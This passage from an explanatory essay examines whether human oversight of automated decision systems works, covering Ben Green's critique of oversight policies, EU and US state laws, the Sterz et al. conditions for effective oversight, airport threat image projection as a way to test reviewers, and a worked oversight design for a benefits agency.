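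The problem in the last row may be the hardest to fix by law. The EDPS also reports on a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which ran experiments with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI designed to reduce bias, and others from one that was not. They were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests before fairness. They already had the power to reject recommendations, so more authority would have helped applicants only if the professionals had wanted to use it on the applicants' behalf.

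### Ben Green's criticism

Ben Green, who ran the bail experiments with Yiling Chen, thinks that rules like these can do more harm than good. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 policies and made an argument with two parts:

1. The policies rely on people to catch an algorithm's errors, and the evidence suggests that people can't do this reliably.
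2. The promise of oversight nevertheless reassures the public, so governments can adopt faulty or controversial algorithms without fixing them.

The second part can misplace blame. If an algorithm harms someone, both its supplier and the agency that bought it can point out that an official had the final say. The official then ends up in the moral crumple zone, blamed for a decision they may have had neither the time nor the information to dispute.

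A Wisconsin case illustrates the reassurance Green has in mind. In 2016 the state's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending, although its maker kept the method secret. The court relied partly on judges' freedom to disagree with the score and required a written warning about the program's limitations. Crootof and colleagues cite a later experiment that found such warnings had limited effects.

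Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The agency could go ahead only after the public had a chance to review both.

The first part of Green's argument is well supported, although people catch some errors, and a few bail judges did better than the algorithm. The second part is harder to establish because it depends on what governments would have done without oversight rules. Some agencies might have abandoned a bad algorithm, while others might have used it without any human oversight, as Michigan's unemployment agency did with MIDAS.

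### The MABA-MABA trap

Crootof and colleagues explain why lawmakers keep writing such rules. Engineers used to list what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at" (MABA-MABA). Software is fast and consistent but handles unfamiliar cases badly, while people are slower and more erratic but understand context. Lawmakers worried about the software's weaknesses therefore add a person, expecting to get the strengths of both. This is a trap because the combination can just as easily have the weaknesses of both, and it can fail in ways that neither would alone.

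Boeing added software to the 737 Max that could push the plane's nose down, and assumed that the pilots would deal with any fault. But it left the software out of their manuals, and they struggled to understand or override it when it activated wrongly. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. A law requiring a human in the loop would not have prevented them, since each plane already had two pilots.

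Crootof and colleagues conclude that the law should regulate the whole system, including the display, the training and the organisation, instead of just inserting a person. They used the 2021 draft of the AI Act as an example of how not to do this. The final version improves on the draft in one respect, by requiring deployers to choose overseers with competence, training and authority. Crootof and colleagues don't argue that people should never be in the loop, and they say they disagree among themselves about how useful people are there.

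### What a legal duty can still achieve

The best reply to Green is that a legal duty gives somebody the standing to object. Without one, a manager can treat an employee who refuses to approve 300 cases in a morning as merely difficult. Under Article 26, she can tell her manager that the hospital must give her the authority and support to do the job. If the hospital ignores her, she can report it to a regulator, and EU whistleblower law protects people who report breaches of the AI Act. But that law doesn't clearly protect a reviewer whose manager marks her down for overriding the software too often, rather than for making a report.

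The duty also helps the people affected. Uber's drivers could challenge a symbolic review because the law required a real one, and the patients suing Cigna rely on California's requirement for a thorough and fair review. In both disputes, a court could examine the company's claim that a person had reviewed the case.

This reply works only if somebody can obtain the evidence, which the organisation usually holds. Two American states have recently approached this problem differently.

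California's No Robo Bosses Act, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2026, takes effect in July 2027. It bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. If they rely primarily on one, a person must first corroborate its output. SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) asks what corroboration means when a supervisor checks the system using its own numbers. In 2018 a lawyer for Amazon wrote that its system generated warnings and terminations for low productivity "without input from supervisors", though Amazon said that supervisors could override it. A supervisor can confirm that a worker's recorded rate was below the target without finding out whether the scanner was broken.

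Colorado's rules, which apply from January 2027, put the burden of proof on the employer. If software ranks or scores a job applicant and the employer sees the result before deciding, the state presumes that the result materially influenced the decision, according to *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026). To rebut this, the employer needs evidence of what else the recruiter considered, how much time they had and whether they had the authority to disagree.

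This reverses the incentive that Article 22 created. A European bank could hope to escape the rule by having an employee look at the score, while in Colorado a recruiter's look at the score triggers the presumption. It also answers part of Green's criticism, because an employer can't just point to the recruiter but has to show what she was able to do. That doesn't prove she reviewed the applications well, since a recruiter with an hour for each one and full authority to disagree might still follow the score every time.

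## How to make oversight work and test that it does

An employer that has to prove its recruiter could really disagree with the software needs to know what a working overseer requires. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk, and set out four conditions:

- Causal power: the overseer can change what the system does or what happens as a result.
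- Epistemic access: she knows enough to recognise a risk and to choose an action that reduces it.
- Self-control: she can decide on an action and carry it out, which she can't do if she is exhausted, drunk or too bored to pay attention.
- Fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risk.

On this account, someone who meets the first three conditions is also morally responsible for what happens. An overseer who lacks causal power is therefore both ineffective and the wrong person to blame.

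How much of each condition an overseer needs depends on the job. Someone working beside a factory robot may need a stop button, while someone checking university applications may only need the power to set a recommendation aside. In both cases, the power must work in practice. Sterz and colleagues call a broken stop button, or an objection that nobody considers, a "pseudo-option".

### Questions an auditor could answer

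| Condition | Question | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | When reviewers reversed decisions last quarter, how many reversals took effect before anyone lost money? | Payment records for each reversal, and an unannounced trial of the stop button |
| Epistemic access | When an appeal overturned a decision, could the reviewer have found out the deciding fact? | The file as she saw it, and a list of the people and records she could consult |
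| Self-control | Does she catch as many errors at the end of a busy shift as at the start? | Catch rates by hour and by workload |
| Fitting intentions | What does she lose by overriding, and what does she gain by approving? | Targets, bonuses, and the appraisals of people who override often |

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* compares two ways of answering such questions. An auditor can use a checklist to confirm, for example, that a stop button exists and that the overseer has had training. This is cheap, but an organisation could meet every item and still miss most errors. The auditor can also watch overseers at work and measure how many errors they catch, but this takes time and expertise and may have to be repeated whenever the software or the staff change. The paper suggests combining the two, for example by running an experiment when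 the checklist gives unclear results.

A checklist is more useful for ruling out an oversight arrangement than for confirming that it is effective. If the stop button doesn't work, nobody needs an experiment to show that the oversight is inadequate. But the participants in the heart-sound study might well have passed a checklist, and they still accepted many wrong answers.

### Fewer cases, chosen well

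Checking everything quickly is often a poor use of a reviewer's time. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which small groups of psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 exam answers, less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the kinds of answer the AI marked badly, or concentrating on borderline grades.

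Software can help choose which cases a person should decide. Sterz and colleagues describe a method called conformal prediction, in which a program gives a set of one or more possible answers. The designers choose how often the set must contain the right answer, say 95% of the time. If the set has one answer, the decision goes through automatically, and if it has several, a person picks from them. For some tasks, people choosing from such a set made more accurate decisions.

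The drawback is that nobody sees the program's confident mistakes. Even with a 95% guarantee, the right answer can be missing from one set in 20, and the guarantee holds only while new cases resemble the old ones. The case of the mother with the £1,900 payment might never reach a reviewer, because the wage record is clear and the deadline has passed. An office that selects cases this way should also send reviewers a random sample of the confident decisions, even though most of them will be correct.

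### Facts from outside the system

Choosing the right cases to review doesn't help if the reviewer has only the information the software has. At AlgoSoc's workshop, participants discussed a welfare system and a health system and then learned what had happened in real life. They concluded that both systems reflected the biases of the people who were supposed to check them, which made unfairness hard for those people to recognise. If caseworkers have always suspected claimants with irregular pay, and software learns from their past decisions, the caseworkers will probably find it reasonable when the software flags such claimants.

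Phoning the claimant can break this circle, but the bail judges' results suggest that staff also need to learn which facts matter. Calls take time, and some claimants will lie.

### A second reader who decides blind

A blind second reader never sees the other answer, so she can't abandon a correct answer for it, as some of the heart-sound participants did. Someone else compares the two answers and deals with disagreements.

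England's breast screening programme has two experts examine each woman's mammograms independently. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, analysed data from about 1.07 million women. Screening found cancer in 8,761 of them, and another 2,046 developed symptoms that led to a diagnosis within three years, so screening found about 81% of the cases. Some of the later cancers may not have been visible at the time of screening. The figures can't show how much the second expert added, because every woman had two.

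The benefit of a second reader depends on what happens when the two readers disagree. As an invented example, suppose each reader misses 20% of cancers and wrongly recalls 4% of healthy women for more tests, and that their mistakes are unrelated.

| Rule | Cancers missed | Healthy women recalled |
|---|---|---|
| One reader decides | 20% | 4% |
| Recall if either reader wants to | 4% | 7.8% |
| Recall only if both want to | 36% | 0.2% |
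| An equally good third reader settles disagreements | 10.4% | 0.5% |

Only the last rule reduces both kinds of mistake, and the third reader would look at only about 8% of healthy women's images. The real gains would be smaller, because a faint tumour is hard for everyone to see. The programme also has to pay for at least twice as many readings. A benefits office could use a second reader only for decisions that would stop a family's whole income.

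### Making it safe to disagree

Reviewers may pay more attention if they expect to have to explain their decisions. But Sterz and colleagues warn that a reviewer who must file a report after every override may let a wrong decision through to avoid writing one. To counter this, an office could ask for the same short explanation for overrides and for a random sample of approvals. It could also leave override counts out of performance appraisals and protect anyone who overrides in good faith and turns out to be wrong.

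Some reviewers have conflicting duties. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a manager who has to invite the best candidates to interview and make sure the hiring software is fair. If the only way to correct an unfair ranking is to invite people who look weaker on paper, the two duties conflict. Giving the fairness check to someone else removes the conflict but means paying another salary.

These ideas rest more on psychological reasoning than on trials of overseers. Making overrides easier will probably also produce more mistaken ones, and Sterz and colleagues note that people in badly designed jobs may override a system just to feel "needed". An office that protects its reviewers should therefore measure how many correct decisions they override as well as how many errors they catch.

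### Keeping skill and attention

Training can expose reviewers to a system's mistakes, and Sterz and colleagues cite research suggesting that this helps people spot errors later. Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular work without the machine, which may also keep skills from fading. A caseworker could spend one day a fortnight deciding cases from the raw records. She would get through fewer cases that day, but auditors could compare her decisions with the software's. It isn't clear how much practice is enough.

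Attention has been easier to study because airports record how well security officers detect weapons in X-rays of bags. European rules make officers stop inspecting X-rays after 20 minutes. *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) compared 22 officers at one airport, who could continue for up to an hour but stop earlier if they felt tired, with 19 others who kept to about 20 minutes. Over four months, the first group detected 85.5% of the weapon images that a program had added to X-rays of real bags, and the second group detected 85.7%.

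In the longer sessions, detection fell over time only when officers inspected bags at a high rate. The officers with longer sessions also reported feeling more engaged, perhaps because they could choose when to stop. Differences between officers explained over five times as much of the variation in detection as time on task, workload, time of day and the date combined. Choosing and training the right people may therefore matter more than the exact length of a shift.

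Breaks can be worthwhile even if they don't improve detection. In an hour-long simulation in *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, officers who took ten-minute breaks detected no more than those who worked straight through, but felt less distressed.

The mammogram experts also set their own pace. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found that the share of cancers the experts detected did not fall as they examined 200 women's images, which took most of them more than two hours. The share of women they recalled for tests dropped from 4.66% to 3.24%, mostly because they raised fewer false alarms. But these experts had something to examine every minute or so, so the results may not apply to a driver watching an empty motorway.

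### Testing with planted errors

Airports test their security officers continuously with a technique called threat image projection. A program inserts a stored X-ray of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. The officer presses a button if she sees something suspicious, and the screen immediately shows whether the item was planted. If it was, someone inspects the bag again without the added image. This measures performance, makes targets less rare, and gives officers feedback they would otherwise hardly ever get.

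An office can test its reviewers by adding decisions it knows to be wrong to their queue, as long as it removes those decisions before they affect anyone. Suppose the reviewers catch all 60 planted errors. They may have been lucky, so their true miss rate may not be zero. But if it were 5%, the chance of catching all 60 would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. The office can therefore be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 5%.

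For *n* planted errors and no misses, the highest plausible miss rate *m* is the solution to:

(1 − *m*)ⁿ = 0.05

This is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large. A few misses raise the limit considerably:

| Planted errors | Missed | 95% confident that the miss rate is below |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 14% |
| 60 | 0 | 5% |
| 60 | 3 | 12% |
| 300 | 0 | 1% |

The result applies to the team, not to each member. If 20 reviewers each received three planted errors, a reviewer who misses half of all errors would still have a one in eight chance of catching all three.

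Judging individuals takes much more data. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million planted images that 728 officers saw over four years. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than luck. When the images were hard enough, about 100 per officer gave a reliability of 0.7, which is adequate for comparing groups. Decisions that affect a person's job, such as compulsory retraining, call for at least 0.8, which took 159 to 324 images per officer, depending on the period. The number rose as more officers scored close to 100%, because that made them harder to tell apart.

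The airport planted images in about 2.9% of bags. At that rate, a caseworker who reviews 80 decisions a day would see 60 planted errors in about 26 working days and 200 in a little over four months.

### Why the override rate can't replace the test

The share of decisions that reviewers override is much easier to collect, but by itself it is weak evidence of how well they catch errors. Suppose reviewers override 100 of 10,000 decisions, or 1%. The software may have made 100 errors, all of which they caught, or 1,000, of which they caught a tenth. It is also possible that all 100 overrides replaced correct decisions with wrong ones.

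To tell these apart, the office has to know which decisions were correct, so it should plant correct decisions as well as wrong ones. Buser and colleagues couldn't measure false alarms at the airport they studied, because officers also reject bags for ordinary reasons such as a large bottle of liquid.

### Why planted errors may be too easy

In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 officers rated 600 planted images and judged 34% of them unrealistic. The weapon sometimes appeared to pass through another object or lay where no attacker would hide it, such as on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of images with loose items in a tray but only 8% of those with a bag, so placing more weapons inside bags would make the images more realistic.

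Officers may also come to recognise images they have seen before. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, people working for the airport tried to smuggle through real prohibited items, and officers detected 79% of the items, a lower rate than for planted images. An officer who catches 90% of planted weapons may therefore catch a smaller share of real ones. Scores on planted images were still useful for comparing officers, because those who scored one standard deviation higher had nearly 1.5 times the odds of passing a smuggling test. Other airports may do much worse. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues cite an undercover operation in which officers missed over 70% of mock weapons.

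A planted error in a case file may stand out because the figure is too round or contradicts the next page. Reusing real mistakes that appeals have uncovered, with the names changed, would make the test more realistic. A file alone cannot test whether a caseworker finds a fact that is missing from it, so the office also needs to invent a claimant and have a colleague answer the phone as that person.

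### Oversight without reviewing every case

People can also oversee a system without approving its decisions one by one. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight. In real-time oversight, someone corrects individual outputs. In systemic oversight, people study many results and change the system. In compliance oversight, people enforce laws and contracts.

Setting limits in advance takes little effort and prevents foreseeable errors. A benefits office could bar its software from treating a single payment as a new monthly wage, which would protect every family in that position without anyone reading their files. Auditing a random sample can reveal errors that nobody foresaw. If a fault affects 1% of decisions, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of containing at least one example. The auditor still has to recognise the error, and by then some families have already lost money. Appeals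 can correct individual mistakes only for the people who file them.

An organisation can also refuse to use the system. Only refusal prevents the system's errors that reviewers, auditors and claimants would all miss. But the organisation then loses any benefits of the software, and the people who make the decisions instead will make mistakes of their own.

Oversight needs somebody with the power to refuse. Participants in AlgoSoc's workshop played developers, overseers or people affected by a system, and every group felt unable to stop it. Each group also tended to assume that the others had more information and control, though all had received the same handouts. Spreading oversight across several people could make this worse. Gaube and colleagues applied their template for documenting oversight to a hiring system and found a risk that two official overseers would each leave responsibility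 to the other. Writing down each person's duties and naming someone who can switch the system off would reduce that risk.

### One design for a benefits agency

Suppose software compares what families declare with what employers report, and each month flags 1,000 payments that should stop under the rules. Without any oversight, 150 of those families would wrongly lose their money. (All the figures in this example are invented.) The agency could place people at five points:

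| When | Who, and what they do | What they can catch | What they can't catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Managers, caseworkers and claimants' representatives decide whether to use the software and set its limits | Foreseeable errors, in every case | Situations nobody thought of |
| Before a payment stops | A caseworker reads the raw records and phones the family | One-off payments, hospital stays | Errors affecting families she can't reach, and errors in payments the software didn't flag |
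| After a payment stops | An appeal officer from another team can restore the money and waive a deadline | Mistakes the family can explain | Mistakes nobody appeals |
| Every month | Auditors check a random sample of all payments, flagged or not | Repeated faults, including underpayments | Very rare faults, and harm already done |
| At any time | A named director can suspend the software | Large failures that staff or claimants report | Failures nobody reports |

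The limits set before launch remove 50 of the wrong flags, leaving 950 flags, of which 100 are wrong. At 20 minutes each, caseworkers need about 317 hours a month to check them, the work of just over two full-time staff. They reach 80% of the families and recognise 90% of the wrong flags among the families they reach, so they keep 72 families from wrongly losing their benefit and miss 28. If a quarter of those 28 appeal and win, 21 families remain wrongly without their benefit. Together, the limits, calls and appeals prevent or repair 86% of the original 150 mistakes.

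Caseworkers couldn't reach most of the 28 families. The agency could keep paying families it can't reach for another two weeks while somebody writes or visits. That would protect 20 families whose payments should continue, but the agency would also keep paying 170 whose payments should stop. At £100 a week, the extra payments to those 170 would cost £34,000 a month, or £1,700 for each family protected, though the agency might recover some of it. Whether that is worth paying is a moral decision, and the people who set the limits should make it before launch.

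To test the caseworkers, the agency could add about 28 invented families to their queue each month, with colleagues answering the phones, and have 60 results in just over two months. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* warns that people can justify almost any arrangement afterwards as the best one possible, so the agency should choose a pass mark before the test begins. If the caseworkers miss more than the agreed number, the director suspends the software, and staff go back to choosing which payments to check until a new arrangement passes.
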